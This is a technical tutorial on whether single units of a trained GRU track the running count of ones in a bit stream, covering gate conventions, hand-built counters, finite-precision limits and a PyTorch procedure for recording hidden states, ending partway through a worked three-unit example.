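# Probing single units of a GRU to find a running count as bits are read in

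## The GRU and what it means for a unit to track a variable

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time. After each element, it computes a new vector of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the element it just read. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a widely used network of this kind. Probing a GRU means recording the hidden state of a trained network and looking for numbers in it that track a quantity of interest. Here the input is a stream of zeros and ones, and the quantity is the number of ones read so far. The question is whether any single coordinate of the hidden state, called a unit (or a neuron, cell or dimension in some papers), tracks this count.

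Bits are useful for testing this because the experimenter can compute the correct count at every step and compare it with the network's internal state. But researchers have published little on GRUs that read bits. Much of the evidence on probing comes from language and vision models, so applying it to a small GRU requires caution.

### How a GRU updates its state

The simplest recurrent network starts with a hidden state of zeros and replaces it at each step with h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1)), where x_t is the input at step t, W and U are matrices of learned weights, and tanh maps any number into the range −1 to 1. Each unit gets a new value at every step, so the network must keep recomputing anything it needs to remember. It is difficult to train such a network to hold information over many steps. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*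 (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GRU to score pairs of English and French phrases, and reported no meaningful result with a tanh unit that lacked gates.

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so sets how much of it passes. The GRU has two gates per unit. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, used, with the usual bias terms (b) added, one step looks like this:

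```
update gate:   z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)
reset gate:    r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t−1) + b_r)
candidate:     candidate_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b)
new state:     h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ candidate_t
```

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit.

The candidate state contains a proposed new value for each unit, and the update gate z_t sets how much of the old value it replaces. If a unit's value is 0.8, its candidate is −0.4 and its gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. If the gate stays at 0.01, the old value keeps about 90% of its weight after ten steps, compared with about 0.1% if the gate stays at 0.5. Because the gate depends on the current input, a unit can keep its value when the bit is 0 and change it when the bit is 1. With a single bit as input, W_z has one weight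 per unit, which is added to the gate's sum only when the bit is 1.

The GRU uses the reset gate r_t only to compute the candidate. The gate scales the old values before the matrix U mixes them, so when every reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends on the current bit alone. Even then, the old state reaches the new one through the (1 − z_t) term and feeds both gates.

These equations also keep every unit between −1 and 1 if the state starts at zero. The candidate lies in that range because it comes out of a tanh. The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, so it stays in the range whenever the old value does. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) concluded from this that a GRU with finite precision cannot count without limit in one unit.

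### Two conventions that change what a gate means

Papers and software use two opposite conventions for the update gate, z. Cho and colleagues wrote the new state as z·old + (1 − z)·candidate, so a gate near 1 keeps the old value. Chung and colleagues swapped the two weights later the same year. Verbal descriptions of the gate are reversed too, though each is correct for its own equations. Cho and colleagues expected units with long memories to have update gates that are "mostly active", whereas in *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2015) the gate has to be closed for a unit to carry its memory forward.

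The disagreement persists in current tools. PyTorch's *GRU* page, which documents the layer in a popular deep-learning library, gives the form in which z keeps. One user of the library's forum took this for a misprint and reported it under the heading *Possible typo in the documentation for GRU*, citing the 2014 paper by Chung and colleagues. Xu (2026), in *Conditional Information Flow and Neural Representability of One-Dimensional Rotated Cluster States*, trained a GRU on 64-bit strings of simulated quantum measurements and used the PyTorch form. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, used the other one. (Their gate equations also print h_t on the right-hand side where they must mean h_(t−1).)

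Versions also differ in where they apply the reset gate. Some apply it to the old state before multiplying by the matrix U, as above, and others apply it to the product.

| Source | New state | Update gate near 0 | Reset gate acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, 2014 | (1 − z)·old + z·candidate | unit holds its value | before the matrix |
| Chung and colleagues, 2015 | (1 − z)·old + z·candidate | unit holds its value | after the matrix |
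| Csordás and colleagues | (1 − z)·old + z·candidate | unit holds its value | before the matrix |
| Cho and colleagues | z·old + (1 − z)·candidate | candidate overwrites unit | before in the encoder, after in the decoder |
| Weiss and colleagues | z·old + (1 − z)·candidate | candidate overwrites unit | before the matrix |
| PyTorch | z·old + (1 − z)·candidate | candidate overwrites unit | after the matrix |
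| Xu | z·old + (1 − z)·candidate | candidate overwrites unit | after the matrix |

For the update gate, the two forms differ only in notation. Because 1 − σ(a) equals σ(−a), flipping the sign of every weight and bias that feeds the gate turns one form into the other, so both describe the same set of networks. In PyTorch, a z near 0.99 means that a unit barely changes, but someone with the other equation in mind will conclude that the unit's value is replaced at every bit. Subtracting PyTorch's gate from 1 before interpreting it avoids this mistake. From here on, z near 0 means that a unit holds its value.

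Moving the reset gate changes which information it blocks. When the gate acts before the matrix, closing it on one unit keeps that unit's old value out of every unit's candidate. When it acts after the matrix, closing it keeps the whole previous state out of that one unit's candidate. A plot of r therefore has a different meaning in each version. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the two versions performed equally well, and PyTorch gives efficiency as its reason for using the "after" version. The *GRU layer* page for Keras, another common library, describes "before" as the default, but the setting in the code is reset_after=True.

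### Why a GRU is convenient to probe

A single-layer GRU has one state vector, h_t. Earlier bits can affect later outputs only through h_t, so recording it captures all of the network's memory. The main alternative, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), has two vectors. Its memory cell c_t accumulates content, and its hidden state is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), where the output gate o_t controls how much of the cell's content appears in h_t. A cell can hold a count while its output gate is nearly shut, and a probe of h_t alone would miss that count. Weiss and colleagues therefore plotted c for their LSTMs and h for their GRUs.

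Having one state vector matters even more to a researcher who wants to alter the memory and observe the effect. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs over the more widely used LSTM because a GRU has a single state to intervene on. This advantage shrinks in stacked GRUs, which have one state vector per layer, and in bidirectional GRUs, which also read the sequence backwards. Part of a bidirectional GRU's state at step t reflects later bits, which makes it harder to interpret a unit as holding the count so far.

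### The variables in a bit stream

A task variable is any quantity that the input up to the current step determines. Four of them matter most for a stream of bits x_1, x_2, and so on:

- The running count n_t is the number of ones up to and including step t. It follows the rule n_t = n_(t−1) + x_t.
- The position is t itself, the number of bits read.
- The parity is 0 if the running count is even and 1 if it is odd.
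- The last bit is x_t.

For the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 they take these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count takes more memory to track than parity, because after t bits it can have t + 1 values, while parity can have only two. Xu uses running parity as the simplest example of how one bit can summarise an arbitrarily long string, and notes that a hidden state should keep only what matters for future predictions. A GRU trained to output parity therefore does not need the count and may not contain a counter.

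The variables are also correlated with each other. In the short sequence above, the correlation between the count and the position is 0.97, so a unit that only rose with time would look at first glance like a counter of ones.

### Three things "this unit encodes the count" can mean

In the weakest sense, a unit tracks the count if its value varies with the count. *Use and usability*, a 2026 survey of how several fields use the word "representation", puts a notion of this kind at the bottom of its scale, where a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not the information is usable or affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Units in a GRU meet it easily, since each is a function of the bits read so far.

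A unit that only holds the last bit can look as if it is counting. Suppose its value is 0.9 after a 1 and −0.9 after a 0, and the network reads random ten-bit sequences. In a sequence with k ones, the last bit is a 1 with probability k/10, so the unit's average value rises in a straight line from −0.9 at a count of zero to 0.9 at a count of ten. A plot of a unit's average value against a variable is called a tuning curve, and this unit's curve would look like an ideal counter's. Supporting even the weak claim in an interesting form requires a tuning curve from many sequences that differs from a flat line by more than chance and keeps its slope when position and last bit are held fixed.

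A stronger claim is that one can read the count from the unit's value. The evidence for this is the accuracy of a probe, a small model that predicts the count from that value, on sequences not used to fit it. The last-bit unit fails this test because, after ten fair random bits, the best guess from the last bit is right 24.6% of the time, the same as always guessing five ones. A parity unit fails for a different reason. The count fully determines its value, but that value only shows whether the count is odd or even.

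Probes can give misleading results. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe can succeed by picking up a feature that merely correlates with the target, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. A probe on one unit has little flexibility to exploit noise, but if a researcher tests hundreds of units and keeps the best, that unit may score well by chance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes two remedies from earlier language research: using a control task to check that the probe is not simply learning the task by itself, and including a correlated variable in the comparison. For bits, the obvious variable to include is position. The same paper also reverses the probe, predicting a network's activations from the variables, but notes that this method is still only observational and cannot establish what role a variable plays in the computation.

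The strongest claim is that the network's output depends on the count held in the unit. Reading the unit's activations cannot establish this. If a unit copies the count perfectly but every weight leading out of it is zero, a probe will recover the count perfectly, yet deleting the unit will change nothing. The output can also depend heavily on a unit that adds no information about the count once the position is known. For example, if one unit holds the count plus the position, another holds the position alone, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first, the output depends on the second unit in this way.

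Both kinds of mismatch occur in trained networks, though the clearest recent cases are in transformers, which process sequences without a recurrent state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in a language model into smaller features and switched them off in groups. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.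 Showing that a network uses a unit's count therefore requires changing the unit's value, leaving everything else alone, and checking that the output changes as it would for a different count.

Philosophers of AI have drawn similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, under which a pattern of activity must carry information about a property and the system must use that information for its task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property, a requirement that the 2025 paper rejects as unnecessary. Even so, misrepresentation is useful to look for in a GRU. If the network reads three ones, the unit sits at its usual value for four, and the output is "four", then the unit's error accounts for the network's error in a way that an error in a unit the network doesn't use would not. Such cases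 are still correlations, since another unit could be driving both errors. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes finer distinctions, separating four relations among features, neural responses and downstream effects.

None of these meanings requires a single unit to carry the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation to neural networks, and argues that what satisfies them is generally not an individual neuron, or even a set of neurons. A GRU could hold the count and use it at every step even if no single unit's activation followed the count more than loosely, so failing to find the count in a single unit does not show that the GRU lacks it.

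## How a GRU can hold a running count in a bounded state

A unit that holds the running count has to move in the same direction each time the bit is 1 and stay where it is when the bit is 0. Its trace is a staircase, flat across the 0s and one step higher (or lower) after each 1. Its value depends only on how many 1s the network has read, so 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 leave it in the same place. Because the unit cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, the steps must eventually shrink.

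Weights chosen by hand can make a unit behave this way. The two designs below, a saturating counter and a near-linear counter, each use a single unit that takes no input from other units. Their tuning curves have different shapes, so it helps to know both designs before looking at a trained network.

### The saturating counter

Let the update gate be 0.1 when the bit is 1 and 0 when it is 0, and let the candidate always be 1. A zero then leaves the unit alone, and a one gives

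```
h_t = 0.9 · h_(t−1) + 0.1
```

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − h_t = 0.9 · (1 − h_(t−1)), so each one removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The unit starts at 0, where that distance is 1. After c ones the distance is 0.9^c, and therefore

```
h = 1 − 0.9^c
```

On the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1, the unit takes the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.271 and 0.344.

Ordinary weights can produce this behaviour. A bias of 10 puts the candidate within a hundred-millionth of 1. A bias of −20 on the gate nearly shuts it when the bit is 0. When the bit is 1, an input weight of 17.8 raises the gate's sum to −2.2, which σ turns into 0.1. The gate never reaches exactly 0, which matters if the bias is weaker. With a bias of −5, the gate is 0.0067 when the bit is 0, and sixteen 0s in a row move the unit about as far as a single 1, so the unit's value would depend on the position in the sequence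 as well as the count.

The steps shrink quickly, from 0.1 for the first to 0.039 for the tenth and about 0.0135 for the twentieth, so the tuning curve rises steeply and then flattens. This bend barely lowers the correlation between the unit's value and the count, which is still 0.96 over the counts 0 to 20, weighted equally.

Eventually the steps become too small to change the stored value. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2^−24 apart, or about 6 × 10^−8, and rounding removes any step smaller than half that gap, about 3 × 10^−8. The step after c ones is 0.1 × 0.9^c, which drops below this threshold at about c = 143. Earlier rounding errors can shift this point slightly, so the unit stops moving near 140 ones. In 16-bit half precision, the same calculation gives a limit of about 57 ones. The count may become unreadable sooner, because after 50 ones the next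 step is only 0.0005 and the output layer has to detect a difference that small.

The unit can count higher if this design is reversed, so that the unit starts at 1 and the candidate is 0. Its value after c ones is then 0.9^c, which shrinks towards 0. Floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1, so the unit can pass through about 830 values before it leaves the normal 32-bit range. In a footnote, Weiss and colleagues mention a similar counter that divides the unit by a constant at every symbol. They add that the GRU cannot reverse this division, so counting down would take a second counter.

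The saturating counter has the same weakness. Suppose a third symbol means "subtract one" and pulls the unit towards −1 with the same gate of 0.1. One such symbol takes the unit from 0.651, its value for ten ones, to 0.486, which lies between its values for six and seven ones.

### The near-linear counter

Steps stay more even if the candidate includes the unit's old value. Give the unit a weight of 1 from itself and an input weight of 0.01, and keep its reset gate open. Let the update gate open fully on a one and shut on a zero. A one then gives

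```
h_t = tanh(h_(t−1) + 0.01)
```

For small a, tanh(a) is approximately a − a³/3, so the unit moves by about 0.01 − h³/3. The second term is negligible when h is near zero.

| Ones read | Saturating: value | Saturating: latest step | Near-linear: value | Near-linear: latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.1000 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.0387 | 0.099 | 0.0097 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.0135 | 0.187 | 0.0078 |
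| 40 | 0.985 | 0.0016 | 0.281 | 0.0023 |

The near-linear counter also has a ceiling of roughly 0.305, because its steps shrink to zero where h³/3 is about 0.01. A smaller input weight makes the steps shrink more slowly. With a weight of 0.001, the twentieth step is only 0.3% shorter than the first, but the output layer then has to distinguish values that differ by 0.001.

This unit can also count down, since an input weight of −0.01 for another symbol gives tanh(h − 0.01). If the experimenter codes the bits as 1 and −1 and the gate stays open throughout, the unit tracks the number of ones minus the number of zeros. Counting down does not exactly undo counting up, because tanh pulls the value towards zero at every step. After ten steps up and ten down, the unit is at −0.0016, about a sixth of a step below where it began. After twenty up and twenty down, it is at −0.021, about two steps below.

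The same pull causes drift if the update gate stays open while the input is silent. Over twenty silent steps, the unit falls from 0.187, its value after twenty ones, to 0.154, its value after sixteen. Closing the gate prevents this drift.

The design also depends on a self-weight very close to 1. At 0.95, the unit loses 5% of its value with each 1 it reads, and after twenty 1s it holds less than thirteen steps' worth. At 1.05, small errors near zero grow by 5% with each 1. More generally, Weiss and colleagues argue that counting in a GRU requires the gates and the candidate to stay at precise values away from their extremes, and that such values are hard to find and keep during training. The saturating counter needs less precision. Its gate also takes an intermediate value when it reads a 1, but 0.11 would work as well as 0.10, provided the output layer learned the corresponding curve.

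### Finite precision and finite automata

Both counters eventually reach a limit, and Weiss and colleagues argued that any single-unit counter in a finite-precision GRU must. An LSTM's memory cell, by contrast, is not confined to a fixed range. When its input and forget gates are both at 1, the cell adds a fixed amount at each step. This is easy to learn because the gates only have to be at their extreme values.

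Spreading the count over several units does not remove the limit. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that finite-precision GRUs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. For one half of the proof, a GRU with m units of k bits each has at most 2^(mk) hidden states. Each symbol takes one of these states to another, so the GRU is itself a finite automaton.

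For the other half, Korsky and Berwick built a GRU that imitates any given automaton. They fixed every update gate at 0.5, let the input act through the reset gates, and solved a system of linear equations for the recurrent weights. The proof assumes finite-precision versions of σ and tanh for which the equations hold exactly. Applied to bits, the construction gives each state its own pair of units, which equal 0.25 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. An automaton that counts to twenty has 21 states, so the GRU has 42 units. Each unit has a tuning curve with a single peak, so a search for units that rise steadily with the count would miss this counter.

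The theorem barely restricts small counts. Ten units of 32 bits allow up to 2^320 hidden states, far more than counting any bit stream requires. The hand-built counters are limited instead by how the update rule moves the unit through its possible values. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) shows that this limit is severe when every gate is exactly 0 or 1 and every candidate is −1 or 1. At each step, a unit then either keeps its old value or moves to −1 or 1, so a unit that starts at 0 can only ever be at −1, 0 or 1. Such a GRU can still imitate any finite automaton with many units, but a single unit cannot count past two. Both designs above therefore depend on intermediate gate or candidate values.

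*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a later teaching text by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), also reports a 2020 result by Merrill and colleagues that GRUs with such extreme gates can do no more than finite automata, while LSTMs can do more.

### Storing depth as an order of magnitude

With unlimited precision, a GRU can count up without bound and can also count down. Korsky and Berwick showed this for strings of nested brackets, where the network has to track the depth, the number of brackets still open. Closing a bracket should undo opening one, so if opening divides a unit's value by 5, closing should multiply it by 5. But an update gate can only shrink the old value.

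Their solution uses a second unit as a clock. In their worked example, which has two types of bracket, every symbol multiplies the clock by 5^−5. An opening bracket multiplies the depth unit by 5^−6, and a closing one multiplies it by 5^−4. All three factors are below 1, so a gate can produce them. Relative to the clock, the depth unit becomes five times smaller at each opening and five times larger at each closing. What remains of its starting value, divided by the clock, therefore scales as 5^(−depth), and the order of magnitude of this ratio gives the depth. In the full construction, the candidate also adds small amounts that record which type of bracket is open. Because all the numbers are tiny, tanh leaves these amounts almost unchanged.

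However, the values shrink at every symbol, even when the depth stays low. After eight symbols the clock is about 10^−28. It would round to zero at the thirteenth symbol in 32-bit arithmetic and at the ninety-third in 64-bit arithmetic, leaving the ratio undefined. The construction also needs infinite weights. A separate unit has to switch permanently if the depth unit ever becomes negative, and since the negative value may be arbitrarily small, no finite weight can always amplify it enough. Korsky and Berwick acknowledge that they "cheated" a little here, and also in using an output function that divides one unit by another. They believed that infinite weights were avoidable but did not know how to avoid them.

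### What trained GRUs do

Even if a GRU can count within some range, training may not produce a counter. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tested this with two artificial languages: a^n b^n, in which n copies of a are followed by n copies of b, and a^n b^n c^n, which adds n copies of c. They trained single-layer networks with ten units to accept strings in the language and reject others. The training strings went up to n = 100 for the first language and n = 50 for the second, and training continued until the networks classified a held-out set perfectly.

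| Network | Language | Where errors began | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | a^n b^n | beyond n = 256 | 100% |
| GRU | a^n b^n | accepted one b too many beyond n = 38 | 87.0% |
| LSTM | a^n b^n c^n | beyond n = 100 | 98.6% |
| GRU | a^n b^n c^n | accepted 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's | 86.9% |

The GRU's errors on a^n b^n grew with length. Beyond n = 97 it also accepted strings with two extra b's, and beyond n = 198 it rejected correct strings. On a^n b^n c^n it rejected correct strings beyond n = 63.

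The accuracies overstate the GRU's ability. Each test set had 1,000 strings, with n chosen at random up to 200 for the first language and 150 for the second, and the number of each letter shifted by at most two. If the five possible shifts were equally likely, a network could reject every string without learning anything and score about 80% on the first test and 96% on the second, which is higher than the GRU's score on the second test.

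Weiss and colleagues do not say what caused the GRU's growing errors, but slightly mismatched counters could produce them. Suppose one saturating counter tracks the a's with a gate of 0.100, another tracks the b's with a gate of 0.099, and the network accepts a string when the two counters are closest to equal. Once n passes about 47, the counters are closer after n a's and n + 1 b's than after n of each.

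The traces also showed LSTM memory cells that rose and fell in nearly straight lines, while the GRUs had no clear counting units. On a^n b^n, some of the GRU's units may have counted over a limited range before becoming erratic at around step 1,750. These traces are weak evidence against counting units, because the training strings had at most 200 symbols. A saturating counter with a gate of 0.1 would look flat over most of such a long trace, even if it worked well on short strings. Researchers have found counting units in a trained GRU elsewhere.

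Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, trained GRUs with two units to predict the next symbol in a^n b^n strings, with n from 1 to 10. With only two units, they could plot the whole hidden state. In the most successful GRU, one coordinate rose with each a, in smaller and smaller steps. At the first b, the other coordinate shifted, and the network then began to count back. An LSTM reading the same string moved in roughly constant steps of about 0.4.

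Results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For each of 20 seeds, Fun and colleagues recorded the largest n that the network handled:

| Network | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 2 units | 0 | 5.20 | 40 |
| GRU, 3 units | 0 | 10.55 | 30 |
| LSTM, 2 units | 0 | 19.25 | 32 |

The best two-unit GRU went further than the best plain LSTM, but the average GRU did much worse, with a mean of 5.20, which is below the longest training length. If every network that learned the training strings scored at least 10, at most seven of the twenty two-unit GRUs learned them. One trained GRU is therefore weak evidence of what GRUs usually learn, so a search for a counting unit should cover several seeds.

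Fun and colleagues attributed the shrinking steps to the update gate, which has to erase part of the old value to add anything new. This is only part of the explanation, because the candidate can restore what the gate removes, as it does in the near-linear counter. When Fun and colleagues gave the GRU separate gates for erasing and adding, it performed about as well as the ordinary two-unit version. Separate gates allow a state to grow without bound, so the remaining obstacle was probably in training. They suspected the reset gate or the lack of an output gate but tested neither.

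Balanced brackets are a harder test, because the count can go up and down many times within one string. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained three-unit networks on 10,000 balanced strings of up to 50 brackets. They counted a string as correct only if the network predicted the permitted next symbols at every step. Over ten runs, the median GRU scored 100% on new strings of the same lengths and 84.38% on strings of 52 to 100 brackets, where individual runs ranged from 67.68% to 95.58%. The median LSTM scored 100% on both sets, and the median tanh network scored 41.89% and 7.19%.

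Small GRUs can therefore learn to count both up and down within their training range, but they lose accuracy beyond it. Reporting only how many ones have been read is easier, because the count never falls. A saturating counter is enough for this task, so a curved tuning curve is at least as plausible a sign of counting as a straight one.

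## Recording the hidden state one bit at a time

To test whether a trained GRU contains either kind of counter, an experimenter needs its hidden state after every bit, paired with the correct count. Recording this takes a few lines of code, but several common mistakes produce wrong numbers that look plausible.

### Before the first bit

The first step is to measure how well the network performs its task, and up to what length. If the network miscounts long sequences, the experimenter learns little from failing to find a clean counting unit there. The training length is an unreliable guide to this limit. The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n failed at lengths well inside its training range. By contrast, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) to report the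 parity of a bit stream. The training sequences had at most ten bits, but the network was still correct at 10,000.

A network can have high average accuracy and still fail at particular counts. Twenty fair random bits contain 16 or more ones only 0.6% of the time, so a network that fails on all such sequences could still give the right total 99.4% of the time. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained GRUs and LSTMs to read 1 to 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. They avoided this problem by testing each quantity, including four left out of training, on 15 sequences. They counted a trial as correct only if every response token and the end marker were right, and analysed the networks only after accuracy had passed 99%.

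The results also depend on which saved version of the network the experimenter records. In van Rossem and Saxe's network, each training sequence at first had its own hidden state. Around the time the training loss reached zero, many of these states merged, and the network began to handle much longer sequences. Versions saved shortly before and after the merger could have similar training losses but very different hidden states.

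The weights must then stay fixed, and dropout must be off. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, so leaving it on gives different states each time the network reads the same bits. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns it off. According to PyTorch's documentation, `inference_mode`, which runs a network without tracking gradients, does not turn off dropout by itself. States recorded in inference mode also cannot be used in later computations that track gradients, which is inconvenient for training a probe on them. The similar `no_grad` setting avoids this restriction. The GRU layer's own dropout acts only between stacked layers, but a single-layer model may still have dropout elsewhere, such as before the output layer. Running one sequence twice and comparing the results will reveal it.

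Finally, the network needs to start from the same hidden state as in training. PyTorch uses zeros by default, but some networks, including Xu's, read a start token before the first bit. In that case, the hidden state after the start token is the one for a count of zero.

### The recording loop

For a single-layer GRU in PyTorch, the procedure looks like this:

```
put the network in evaluation mode, with gradients off
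h = starting state
count = 0
store t = 0, count, h
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    x    = encode(bit[t])
    r    = sigmoid(W_ir x + b_ir + W_hr h + b_hr)
    keep = sigmoid(W_iz x + b_iz + W_hz h + b_hz)
    h    = GRUCell(x, h)
    y    = output_layer(h)
    count = count + bit[t]
    store t, bit[t], count, h, r, z = 1 - keep, y
```

The encode function must present bits in the same form as in training. Xu's GRU, for instance, turns each bit into a vector of eight learned numbers and passes that vector to the recurrent layer.

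PyTorch's *GRUCell* performs a single update and returns only the new state. The full GRU layer does not return its gates either, so the loop computes them from the weights. It must do this before replacing h, because both gates at step t depend on the state before bit t. The last line subtracts PyTorch's update gate from 1 to match the convention chosen earlier. The experimenter can check the gates by computing the candidate and confirming that (1 − z)·old + z·candidate gives the new state. If the code reverses the update gate or applies the reset gate on the wrong side of the matrix multiplication, the result will generally differ from the state GRUCell returns.

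Sequences that begin with the same bits share their early states. The 1,024 ten-bit sequences pass through only 2,046 states after the starting one, so it is easy to record every sequence of up to ten bits. Van Rossem and Saxe likewise defined one state of their network for each possible sequence. If two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network will treat them identically from then on. If this happened with 1 0 0 and 1 1 0, which have different counts, no probe could recover the count from the state.

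### Checking the recording

Running the whole sequence through the GRU layer in one call should give the same states as the loop, within a small tolerance. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that the order of floating-point additions affects the result and batched and unbatched computations can differ slightly. Single precision carries about seven decimal digits, so differences around 10^−6 are usually harmless. A difference of 0.01 more likely comes from a mistake, such as the wrong starting state. If the cause is unclear, repeating both runs in double precision, which carries about 16 digits, settles it, because the difference will shrink greatly if it comes from rounding.

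Some Nvidia GPUs also offer a faster mode, TensorFloat-32, that uses only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa, or about three decimal digits. PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix multiplications. After fifty ones, neighbouring counts in a saturating counter differ by only about 0.0005, so an output layer can barely distinguish them if this mode is on.

The count after bit t should be paired with the state after bit t, but papers number these states differently. Grant and colleagues write the state after token x_t as h_(t+1). Xu's description is ambiguous. The text gives the input at site j as the previous bit, so h_j would depend on only the first j − 1 bits, but the prediction formula implies that h_j also depends on bit j. Flipping one bit in the middle of a sequence and rerunning the network is a simple way to check the pairing without relying on notation. The earlier states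 should stay the same, and the first state to change is normally the one to pair with the count after that bit.

Stacked GRUs need a separate recording for each layer. PyTorch's "output" contains the last layer's hidden state at every step, while "h_n" contains the hidden states of all layers at the final step only. Calling the GRU on one bit at a time and passing "h_n" back in as the next starting state gives every layer's hidden state at every step.

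Bidirectional GRUs fail the bit-flip test because of their backward pass. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Clarification regarding the return of nn.GRU*, the last output of this pass is at output[0], so the backward half of the state at the first bit already depends on all the later bits. The experimenter has to record such a network from full-sequence runs and separate the two directions. In a stacked GRU, separating them works only for the first layer, because the second layer receives both directions as input and even its forward half depends on later bits.

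A common way to batch sequences of unequal length is to pad the shorter ones with zeros, but in a bit stream a zero is also a real input. The GRU keeps updating on the padding, so h_n contains the state after the padding. PyTorch's packed sequences avoid this by recording where each sequence ends.

### A three-unit example

A small GRU with known weights provides a test for the recording code, and shows how easily other units can resemble a counter. It has three units:

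- Unit A is the saturating counter from the previous section, whose gate opens to 0.1 only when the bit is 1.
- Unit B is a clock. Its gate is 0.1 and its candidate is 1 at every step.
- Unit C is a fading memory of recent bits. Its gate is always 0.1, and its candidate equals the current bit.

With every recurrent weight at zero, the following weights approximate these values closely:

| Unit | Gate: input weight | Gate: bias | Candidate: input weight | Candidate: bias |
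|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.8028 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | −2.1972 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | −2.1972 | 10 | 0 |

The gates and candidates are computed as they were for the saturating counter. C's candidate is 0 when the bit is 0 because tanh(0) is 0. The reset gates have no effect because they act only on recurrent terms, which are all zero here.

PyTorch stacks its weights in the order reset, update, candidate, and its update gate has the opposite sign. The nine input weights are therefore 0, 0, 0, −17.8028, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, and the nine input biases are 0, 0, 0, 20, 2.1972, 2.1972, 10, 10, 0. All other weights and biases are zero. Without the sign flip, unit B jumps to 0.9 at the first bit instead of 0.1.

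All three units start at 0. At each step, B becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1. C does the same when the bit is 1, but when the bit is 0 it only shrinks to 0.9 times its old value. A follows B's rule when the bit is 1 and stays put when it is 0. For example, after two bits of the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, the units are at 0.1, 0.19 and 0.09. The third bit is a 1, so they move to:

```
A: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.190
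B: 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.271
C: 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.181
```

The full traces are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 0.570 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.237 | 0.213 | 0.292 | 0.262 |

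All three units tend to rise with the count. Over these eight steps, the correlation with the count is 0.999 for A and about 0.965 for B and C. In a trained network with less tidy traces, any of them could look like a counter.

Pairing each state with the wrong count can reverse the ranking, making B, the clock, look like a better counter than A, the real counter. If the experimenter pairs the count after each bit with the state before it, A's correlation falls to 0.92. B's stays at 0.965 because the clock's previous value is a linear function of its current one.

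The sequence 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 has the same length and the same number of ones:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
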